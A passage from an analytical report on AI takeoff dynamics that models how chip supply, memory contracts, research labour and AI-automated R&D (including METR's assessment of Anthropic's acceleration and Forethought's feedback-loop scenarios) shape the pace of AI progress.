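| Minimum contracted sales | $100 billion | About $150 billion |
| Customers' financial commitments | $22 billion | $32 billion |

S&P Global (2026) reports that about $18 billion of the June commitments was cash. According to Earnings Whispers, the first 16 agreements covered only about 20% of Micron's DRAM and a third of its NAND through 2030, so most of its output was still exposed to market prices. Customers have now committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output.

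Spread over five years, the guaranteed $150 billion comes to $30 billion a year. That is less than a quarter of the $133 billion Micron earned in its 2026 financial year, but about twice what it earned in 2023, during the last slump. The contracts therefore protect Micron from another year like 2023 but not from a collapse in prices.

Long contracts have failed to prevent a slump before. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, signed many during the shortage of 2021, but its revenue still fell about 9% in 2023. Some customers chose to pay for capacity they didn't use. AI companies that ran out of money might not be able to make such payments. Samsung's agreements also let the two sides renegotiate every year.

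Contracts can also make a glut larger. Micron's finance chief said that the agreements gave the company enough certainty about demand to build new fabs. If customers have overestimated their needs, memory makers will build too much capacity, and the customers will bear more of the loss. That is better for the supply of AI compute than cancelled orders, because customers that have to pay for memory anyway have a good reason to use it.

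### How long a slump would interrupt AI compute

A slump like the earlier ones would slow the growth of AI compute without stopping it. Suppose companies start a year with 100 units of compute and add 100. If deliveries fell by 29% the next year, as silicon shipments did in 2001, they would add 71, and the stock would grow by 36%, from 200 to 271.

A financial crisis could hit AI harder than any past slump hit the chip industry as a whole. If deliveries stopped for a year, the stock would stay completely flat at 200 units. To meet the earlier test for steps, the stock would then have to quadruple in a year. That would take 600 new units, six times the deliveries of the best year before the halt. Unsold chips might provide 100 of them, but fabs would have to make the rest. In 2010, when chipmakers had idle fabs to restart, silicon shipments grew by only about 40%.

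Cancelling plants would do more lasting damage. If memory makers stopped building fabs in 2029, as they did after the last slump, existing fabs could supply AI companies for a while, but the next shortage would come in the early 2030s.

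## Translating compute growth into AI progress

If compute stopped growing for a while, AI progress would slow but not stop, because researchers could keep improving software on the chips they already have. How much it slowed would depend on how developers use their compute, which goes to training new models, running the experiments that lead to better software and, increasingly, running AI systems that do part of the research.

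### Research as a product of labour and compute

Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Ryan Greenblatt combined the two inputs in a simple formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. (Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic announced in 2026.)

Speed of software progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments, both measured relative to a starting level of 1. L = 4 means that everyone at the company thinks, codes and holds meetings four times as fast, which would help much more than hiring four times as many people.

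If labour rises fourfold and compute stays flat, software improves 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast. Doubling compute alone makes software improve 1.37 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the weights and finds a labour weight anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Greenblatt's formula. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the formula becomes

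Speed of software progress = 1 ÷ (0.55/L + 0.45/C).

The speed can then never exceed about 2.2 times its starting value (1/0.45), however large L becomes, because researchers end up waiting for their experiments.

| Change | Greenblatt's formula | Labour weight 0.3 | Labour weight 0.7 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the labour | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 times the compute | 1.37 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
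| 4 times both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unlimited labour | No limit | No limit | No limit | 2.2 |

Greenblatt thinks the first formula is about right for changes of less than thirtyfold but might fail for larger ones. The choice of formula matters less than the weights for a modest speed-up, but it matters a great deal if AI multiplies research labour a hundredfold.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better software and one third to larger training runs. If labour rises fourfold while compute keeps growing as usual, software progress runs at 2.1 times its old pace and overall progress at about 1.75 times. In a flat stretch, when compute stops growing, larger training runs contribute nothing, and overall progress falls to two thirds of 2.1, or 1.4 times its old pace. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would be 1.1 times. So AI could keep progress at its old pace through the start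 of a flat stretch, if it really made researchers four times as fast.

### A flat stretch year by year

That speed would not last, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose that a year of research at constant effort always adds the same amount to software efficiency. If efficiency starts at 1 and is growing at a rate of 3.5-fold a year, it initially rises by 1.25 units a year (the natural log of 3.5). With no increase in labour or compute, it reaches 2.25 after one year, 3.5 after two and 4.76 after three. The annual growth factor therefore falls from 2.25 in the first year to 1.36 in the third.

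The table applies this to a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year and then stops growing. Before the stop, its effective compute grows 14-fold a year (4 × 3.5).

| Research labour during the flat stretch | Growth factor, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 2.25 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| Grows fourfold a year, elasticity 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.88 | 1.52 |
| Grows fourfold a year, Greenblatt's formula | 2.88 | 2.40 | 2.25 |
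| Grows tenfold a year, Greenblatt's formula | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.55 |

Labour has to grow about tenfold every year to keep software improving at its old rate. Even then, the yearly growth factor of effective compute is only a quarter of what it was, so a complete halt in compute growth would be visible in every row. Labour might not grow nearly that fast. AI researchers run on chips too, so while the chip supply is flat, a developer can run more of them only by reducing the compute each one needs or by taking chips from other uses. It is an open question whether software gains can lead to further gains in this way.

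A complete halt is also much more severe than the slumps considered so far. If chip output stayed level for a year, the installed stock would still grow by two thirds. Effective compute would then grow 4.0-fold with no extra labour or, by Greenblatt's formula, 5.2-fold if labour quadrupled over the year. The usual 14-fold growth is 3.5 times the first figure and 2.7 times the second, and both ratios are below the 4 used earlier as a test for steps.

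The starting figure of 3.5 is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. It also suggests that better training data may account for most of the gains.

Some software gains may depend on larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique saves 10% in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. If many techniques work like this, some apparent software progress is a benefit of scale and would stop when training runs stopped growing. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their software progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time. Companies have not published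 the data that would settle this.

### A forecast that ties progress to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the strictest estimate of how much compute matters. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months.

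They first assume that time horizon depends on the effective compute used in training. They also assume that the rate of software improvement depends on how much compute is spent on experiments and how hard new ideas have become to find. In the long run, this makes the growth rate of software efficiency proportional to that of experiment compute. Finally, they note that time horizon and research compute both grew at steady exponential rates in the data. The two growth rates must therefore be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizon.

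This argument leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI researchers drive progress without more chips. In an appendix they add human staff, with a weight of 0.67 for labour, and assume that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That small difference is weak evidence about the effect of AI labour, which could grow far faster than a company can hire.

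A test of one part of the theory used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same software but different amounts of training compute. If the theory is right, time horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient combination of model size and data. The trend flattened somewhat at the top. The test supports the link between training compute and capability, but it could not measure the effect of labour, because the software barely varied within each family.

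The measured slope can be used to express a flat stretch in terms of capability. Each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies time horizon by about 2.8. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, time horizon therefore doubles every seven months, which matches the historical trend.

| Situation | Doubling time of time horizon |
|---|---|
| Compute grows fourfold a year | 7 months |
| A year of level chip output, labour quadruples | 11 months |
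| A year of level chip output, no extra labour | 13 months |
| First year with no growth in compute or labour | 23 months |
| Third year with no growth in compute or labour | 5 years |

In the last row, time horizon grows by a factor of 1.15 a year, compared with 3.3 before the halt. This is clearly a flat stretch, but it would fail the test for steps because the ratio between the two growth factors is 2.9, below the threshold of 4. The threshold therefore works for compute but is too strict for time horizon.

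Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, this slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

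The projected slowdown has not begun, so the results of 2026 cannot yet confirm or refute those dates. They do test the claim that progress moves in proportion to compute, which so far looks too strong. If the claim were true, doubling the speed of progress would require compute to grow sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That fits the steady fourfold growth mentioned earlier, and OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Yet Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before.

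### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence for that acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They did not test the unreleased models.

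Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
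| Main analysis of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The capability index is Anthropic's version of one designed by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks in a single score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

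METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. One interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the redactions took out most of the evidence it found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of software progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which one would need to predict the effect of a flat stretch. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep other developers from speeding up. METR's judgement deserves considerable weight because it took no payment and could disclose where its conclusions relied on redacted evidence, but the 80% is still a guess based on data that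 outsiders cannot examine.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Software is only part of progress, so it would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute have equal weights, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps tenfold, because the rate at which ideas get harder to find has risen since the acceleration began.

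We can use the same reasoning to test how well labour can replace compute. Suppose that progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain. AI alone then makes overall progress 1.72 times as fast and software progress 2.08 times as fast. Speeding up software that much takes about 4 times the labour under Greenblatt's formula, and about 18 times with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If progress is 2.0 times as fast instead, the figures become 4 and about 120. An elasticity as low as 0.5 is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's estimate, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers extra compute.

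Staff surveys are too unreliable to settle how much AI speeds up research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Greenblatt guessed at the time that the true speed-up in labour was about 1.55 times. By October, staff voting in informal Slack polls put the gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold, which METR treated as very loose evidence. People tend to answer such questions by thinking of the tasks AI does well and overlooking the time they spend in meetings or waiting.

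### How much of the speed-up came from research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but not growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips to match. If AI makes labour K times as productive, and the company also provides K times the compute for experiments, Greenblatt's formula gives a K-fold speed-up. Labour accounts for 55% of that speed-up and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same ratio attributes 44% of the total speed-up to AI and 36% to research compute, with the other 20% due to other factors.

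The interviews partly support this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but AI now lets them try far more. Another said they were now limited only by ideas and compute, not by coding. Trying more ideas means running more experiments, which need chips.

Tadepalli assumes that extra research compute costs the same however much Anthropic already uses. But Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. The more expensive that is, the less compute Anthropic would add and the more credit should go to AI. The full 80% would be attributable to AI only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute.

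A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic would have had to devote a much larger share of its compute to experiments. Under Greenblatt's split between software and training, doubling overall progress requires software to improve about 2.5 times as fast. If both labour and experiment compute contributed to this speedup, each would have to be 2.5 times its usual trend. Total compute was growing fourfold a year, so experiment compute would have had to grow tenfold in about a year. Experiments would then have gone from, say, 20% of Anthropic's compute to 50%, while customer demand was also growing quickly. That is possible, but there is no public evidence that it happened.

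The dispute matters because a period of flat chip supply would remove only the part of the speed-up that comes from extra chips. If labour produced all of a 2.5-fold gain in software progress, the gain would continue at first and then shrink as ideas got harder to find. If labour and compute each rose 2.5-fold, removing the extra compute would reduce the gain to about 1.7-fold.

METR saw no significant limit from experiment compute over the next twelve months, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in that time. Tadepalli thinks this is true only because Anthropic can keep adding research compute. If so, METR's finding is a forecast for a company whose chip supply is growing quickly, and it would not apply to one whose supply had stopped.

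### Algorithms and the size of training runs

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

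A run of that size is small compared with what Anthropic's owned and rented chips could do. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated maximum, the 1.19 million H100 equivalents Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could complete 10^26 operations in two and a half days. A quarter of those chips could do a run ten times larger in about 100 days. Training runs could therefore keep growing through a year or two without new chips, if Anthropic were willing to move compute from other uses. The earlier table leaves out this reserve, so it overstates the damage from a short halt.

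But developers use most of the compute that doesn't go into final training runs for other work, including the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Software can account for most of the gains even if developers need more and more chips to find the next improvement.

### Evidence from other developers

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. If that explanation is right, a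 flat stretch in compute would hurt Google DeepMind more than a company whose gains come from AI labour.

Its position may have changed since. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He gave no measurement to compare with the October figures.

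OpenAI's data suggest that pretraining progress has accelerated, but they don't show why. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers fine-tune it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so a stronger focus on programming could explain part of the change. Larger training runs, better data and better algorithms would also lower the loss. If a few unusually large runs caused the faster decline, it could end once they are complete, whereas better algorithms could keep the loss falling.

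These three companies do not provide a clean test of Greenblatt's formula, because none has published figures for its research labour and experiment compute alongside its progress. Their results do rule out a fixed ratio between chips and progress. Compute grew quickly at all three, but the reported changes in pace ranged from none to one measure falling seven times as fast.

### Steps that chip supply did not cause

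Capability charts can look stepped even when compute and research are advancing smoothly, partly because outsiders see a model only when its developer releases it. Suppose a developer's best internal model gains one point a month on some index, and the developer releases a new model every nine months. The public record would then jump nine points every nine months and stay flat in between. Averaging over several releases would show the steady gain of one point a month.

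Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. That explanation no longer fits once the data include unreleased models, which METR could date by when most Anthropic staff gained access to them. Adding these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump.

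A new training method can also produce a real jump that has little to do with new fabs. Epoch AI compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with earlier models. On three measures, the data best fit a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Reasoning models arrived together with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, so it's hard to isolate the cause. But developers made these gains by using their chips differently, and the timing can be explained without a sudden increase in chip supply.

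Benchmarks can also make steady progress look like a sudden step, because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. In the invented example below, a model's ratio of successes to failures rises sixteenfold every year, so the underlying rate of progress is constant.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per failure | 1/256 | 1/16 | 1 | 16 | 256 |
| Score | 0.4% | 6% | 50% | 94% | 99.6% |

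The score gains about 6 points in the first year, 44 in each of the next two and 6 in the last. Progress would look flat, then fast, then flat again from the scores alone. Plotting the ratio of successes to failures on a logarithmic scale turns the curve back into a straight line, but this becomes unreliable near the top because, at a score of 99.6%, a handful of faulty questions can change the ratio severalfold.

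Indexes that combine easy and hard benchmarks reduce this problem, but they need new hard tasks to replace those models have mastered. METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly near their ceilings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' research abilities are also getting harder to measure. Changing only the assumption about task difficulty moved METR's estimate for Anthropic between 1.1 and 2.9, a wider range than many supply shocks would produce.

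A flat stretch caused by chip supply should first show up as slower growth in developers' own compute. Their unreleased models would then improve more slowly, probably some months later, since developers need time to run experiments on new chips and use the results to build models. Developers that depend on the same chips would slow down at around the same time, unless one of them had secured a larger share. The slowdown would also appear on hard benchmarks and in pretraining loss, neither of which is close to a ceiling.

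The acceleration at Anthropic shows none of the signs expected if new fabs had caused it. Anthropic's spending on compute followed a steady trend, and Google DeepMind reported no matching change in October. Anthropic may have shifted chips towards experiments, but that would be a new use of existing supply rather than the result of a new fab.

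## Adding the feedback loops in software, chip design and factories

The calculations so far include AI only as a source of demand for chips. But AI could also design better chips and help build the fabs that make them. Software, chip design and fab building might then speed up at different times, which is the last candidate cause of steps.

In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a feedback loop for each.

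| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Odds of accelerating by itself | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | Training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Adapting fabs and making the new chips (many months) | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | All work on building and running fabs, from mining onwards | Building new fabs (years) | 80% | 5 |

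Room for growth is how much a loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits. The figure for chip production assumes only energy captured on Earth, and using all the sun's energy would add nine orders of magnitude. All the numbers are very rough, and the odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because that work is entirely virtual and AI developers already have data on how their staff do it. Chip research should follow later, since much of the knowledge passes from engineer to apprentice and the experiments need a laboratory. Building chip factories would come last because it needs capable robots. Each loop would keep running after the next one started, so the probability of acceleration rises to 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three.

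The delay in each round limits how often a loop can feed back on itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time and shows that, however large the gains in each round, growth cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. In three years, a software loop with three-month training runs can complete 12 rounds, while a loop that requires new fabs completes about one.

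### When a loop accelerates

A loop accelerates if each doubling takes less time than the one before. For software, let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when researchers double their total effort to date. The effort needed for each doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). But AI that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research on the same chips, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. This ratio is less than 1, and the loop accelerates, whenever r is above 1.

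The table assumes that the first doubling takes two months. It leaves out training delays and any shortage of compute for experiments.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | About 3,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 9 years |
| 1 | Equal | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 13 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 5 months |

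Forethought uses a central estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence is compatible with both a thousandfold gain in under half a year and a burst that ends after three or four doublings.

For chip technology, each doubling of research effort has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. The figure would be lower if AI did the research, because AI can multiply the thinking but not the laboratory equipment. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many fabs and robots, so r is about 1 even if the robots don't improve. Chip production is therefore the loop most likely to accelerate eventually, although it also has the longest delay.

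The software loop may not yet be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) calculates that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Judging by engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. This is a rough estimate, and it predates METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace.

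Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a loop can pass this threshold and later fall below it if data, human judgement or compute for experiments becomes scarce, in which case growth would come in a spurt.

### The gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

Forethought finds three paths fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip research are too weak to accelerate without robot-built fabs. Effective compute grows at about its 2020–2024 pace at first, then faster, until it doubles within months or less. In the rapid scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in chip design and fab building before software progress slows, so there is no noticeable pause.

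Only the bumpy scenario has a flat stretch. In that scenario, software quickly improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and hardware-driven growth starts slowly some time later. This is the strongest case for a stepwise takeoff because it doesn't depend on fabs happening to open at the same time.

Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly three orders of magnitude. Physical limits are unlikely to stop a burst of software progress at that point. Language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as humans do, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), so software could improve by five orders of magnitude just to match the brain. Some estimates of the ceiling are much higher, including one that implies an ideal brain could be the size of a honeybee's if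 it learned for a million years. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this in its *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), but even a much lower ceiling would leave room for more than three orders of magnitude.

Something else would have to end the burst, either ideas becoming much harder to find or a scarce input. If the scarce input were compute for experiments, data centres and fabs ordered before the burst would keep adding chips, and software would keep improving at the pace those chips allowed. Software progress would come closest to stopping if ideas became much harder to find, but then new fabs would also do less to speed it up again.

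### A dated example

Suppose AI takes over software research in January 2028 and makes software a thousand times as efficient within a year. After that, software efficiency grows by only 50% a year. The installed stock of chips doubles every year, thanks to fabs that firms had already ordered. Chipmakers order extra fabs as soon as the software burst begins, but these take three years to deliver a useful number of running chips.

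| Year | Growth in compute | Growth in software | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2-fold | 3.5-fold | 7-fold |
| 2028 | 2-fold | 1,000-fold | 2,000-fold |
| 2029 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 3-fold |
| 2030 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 3-fold |

The extra fabs start to contribute in January 2031, two years after the burst ends. The shortest possible flat stretch follows from a simple sum:

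Flat stretch = wait before firms order + time from order to running chips − length of the software burst.

| Case | Wait before ordering | Order to running chips | Software burst | Flat stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms order when the burst begins | None | 3 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Firms order when the burst ends | 1 year | 3 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| AI halves the build time | None | 1.5 years | 1 year | 6 months |
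| Software burst lasts three years | None | 3 years | 3 years | None |

Firms may well hesitate, as memory makers did before the current shortage. The case where AI halves the build time is also too optimistic, because the most capable AI would arrive only towards the end of the burst, when builders would already have been working for months.

Better chip designs could fill part of the gap, because existing fabs can make many of them without new machines. Suppose AI-designed chips four times as powerful go into production in time for 2030. Fabs would then add four units of computing power instead of one to an existing stock of one unit. The stock would grow fivefold instead of doubling, and effective compute would grow 7.5-fold instead of threefold. Nvidia's chips already improve about fourfold every two years, so AI would only have to bring one generation forward. Larger gains might need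 new lithography machines, which ASML would have to build and chipmakers would have to install.

### How far AI could speed up fab building

AI could help with a fab long before robots can build one. It could plan the construction, prepare permit applications and train technicians, whose quick courses take only eight to ten weeks. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes workers who wear cameras and microphones and get constant advice from AI. Forethought guesses that physical output could rise about tenfold before robots take over, through more productive workers, better-run firms and office staff switching to manual work. But that figure covers the whole economy, and ten times as many productive workers could not finish one building ten times as fast, partly because concrete needs about a month to reach full strength.

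How much time AI could save also depends on which stages overlap. In the earlier example, the 15-month wait for machines falls within the 24 months of construction. If installing and qualifying the machines then takes 14 months, the first output comes after 38 months.

| What AI speeds up | Time to first output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 months |
| Construction takes half as long | 29 months |
| Construction and qualification take half as long | 22 months |
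| Machines also arrive in half the time | 19 months |

Halving construction time saves only nine months because the building is then ready before its machines are. To halve the whole lead time, AI would have to speed up the toolmakers and their suppliers as well.

Raising the yield, the share of chips that work, may be harder to speed up. A leading-edge process has thousands of steps, and engineers don't fully understand how these affect one another. A change at step 50 can cause defects at step 350, so engineers have to run real wafers, look for defects, adjust the process and try again. Each run can take months, and some faults appear only at high volume.

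Suppose a fab needs six rounds, each with three months of processing and one month of analysis, for a total of 24 months. If AI did the analysis instantly, the six rounds would still take 18 months. If AI also learned enough from each round to need only three, they would take nine months. The time saved therefore depends mainly on how many rounds AI could eliminate, which depends on how well it could predict the results of a production run. Chipmakers' data would settle this, but they have good reason to keep it secret.

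An engineer who develops AI for a chip fab estimates that AI that did all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to only 17–18% over the next two to three years. Humanoid robots would hardly change that, because machines already do nearly all the work inside a modern fab and people mostly maintain and repair them.

The estimate is a guess based on experience, and it is more convincing for the next few years than for a whole takeoff. It assumes AI that is fast but no better at engineering than people, but a thousandfold gain in software would probably produce much more capable AI. The engineer said that a rise in ASML's output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years would be evidence against the estimate. ASML already plans to reach about 110 by 2028 without such AI.

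In the delayed-growth equation, cutting the lead time from four years to one only about doubles annual growth, from 35% to 76%. For chip production to surge, firms would also have to build far more per year from the capacity they had.

### Robots that build factories

Robots could provide that extra building capacity. Forethought calls the result an industrial explosion, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It would start later than the software burst and run more slowly at first, partly because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI at once but would need years to make millions of robots. Much later, the number of atomic-scale machines might double in days or weeks.

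The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. With abundant AI to control them, Forethought estimates that robots and the factories they need could at first double in about a year. The main evidence is that American manufacturers produced nearly $1 of value in 2022 for every $2 of physical capital they used. If they had turned all that output into new capital, their capital would have doubled in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under expert control might double their capital in one year.

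A separate calculation starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But robots would also have to build new factories, and building those quickly is expensive, which brings the estimate back up to about a year.

A year is probably too short a doubling time for fabs. Much of what manufacturers make, such as food and fuel, cannot serve as machinery, and lithography machines are far harder to copy than average factory equipment. An appendix to the same essay gives an estimate of a few years for the first doubling.

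Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises the common shortcut of forecasting how fast machines could multiply from examples such as fruit flies. Fruit flies can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but this is weak evidence about machines. Epoch AI would prefer engineers to take one technology and work out how quickly AI could build it. It could name only one public attempt, Damon Binder's analysis of a minimal solar power system that robots might double within weeks. That result does not carry over to fabs, because they depend on a much longer chain of specialist suppliers.

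Forethought expects the growth rate of robots to double after their number has doubled one to five times. If it takes three doublings, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. The dated example can continue from January 2031 if we assume that robots take over fab building then, that their first doubling takes a year and that the stock of chips grows as fast as the number of robots.

| Year | Growth in compute | Growth in software | Growth in effective compute |
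|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 3-fold |
| 2032 | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2033 | 3.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 2034 | 10.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 16-fold |

The earlier test for steps requires 12-fold growth in a year, which does not happen until 2034. The slow period therefore lasts five years, although the extra fabs began to open after two. If the first doubling of robots took three years instead of one, the new burst would not arrive until about 2044. So even in the scenario most favourable to steps, the hardware burst builds up gradually after the software burst ends abruptly.

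### Comparing the takeoff with the lead time

Dividing the length of a takeoff by the lead time for new fabs gives a rough idea of how much those fabs can shape it.

| Length of takeoff | With a three-year lead time | What new fabs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one lead time | Under 3 years | Very little, because the takeoff runs on capacity that firms ordered beforehand |
| One to three lead times | 3–9 years | Cause one or a few surges in supply |
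| More than three lead times | Over 9 years | Add to growth that becomes steadily smoother |

During a short takeoff, fab capacity limits how much compute is available. If the world's stock of chips triples in a year, as it did in 2025, a one-year takeoff ends with three times as many chips as it started with, however many anyone orders in the meantime. If the five leading labs also took every chip that others use, they could multiply their own compute by another 2.6, or about eightfold in total. Any further growth would have to come from software.

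The upper limit of three lead times comes from how quickly waves fade in the delayed-growth equation. After three lead times, a wave has gone through two cycles and kept only 1–3% of its height relative to the trend. Waves can outlast this limit if firms repeatedly over-order, as in the silicon cycle.

A takeoff that lasts one to three lead times would not necessarily happen in steps either. A repeating pattern would still need an outside cause, such as a software burst followed by a hardware burst. The relevant lead time is the one during the takeoff. If AI cut it from three years to one, a three-year takeoff would last three lead times instead of one, and chip supply would grow more smoothly.

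### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

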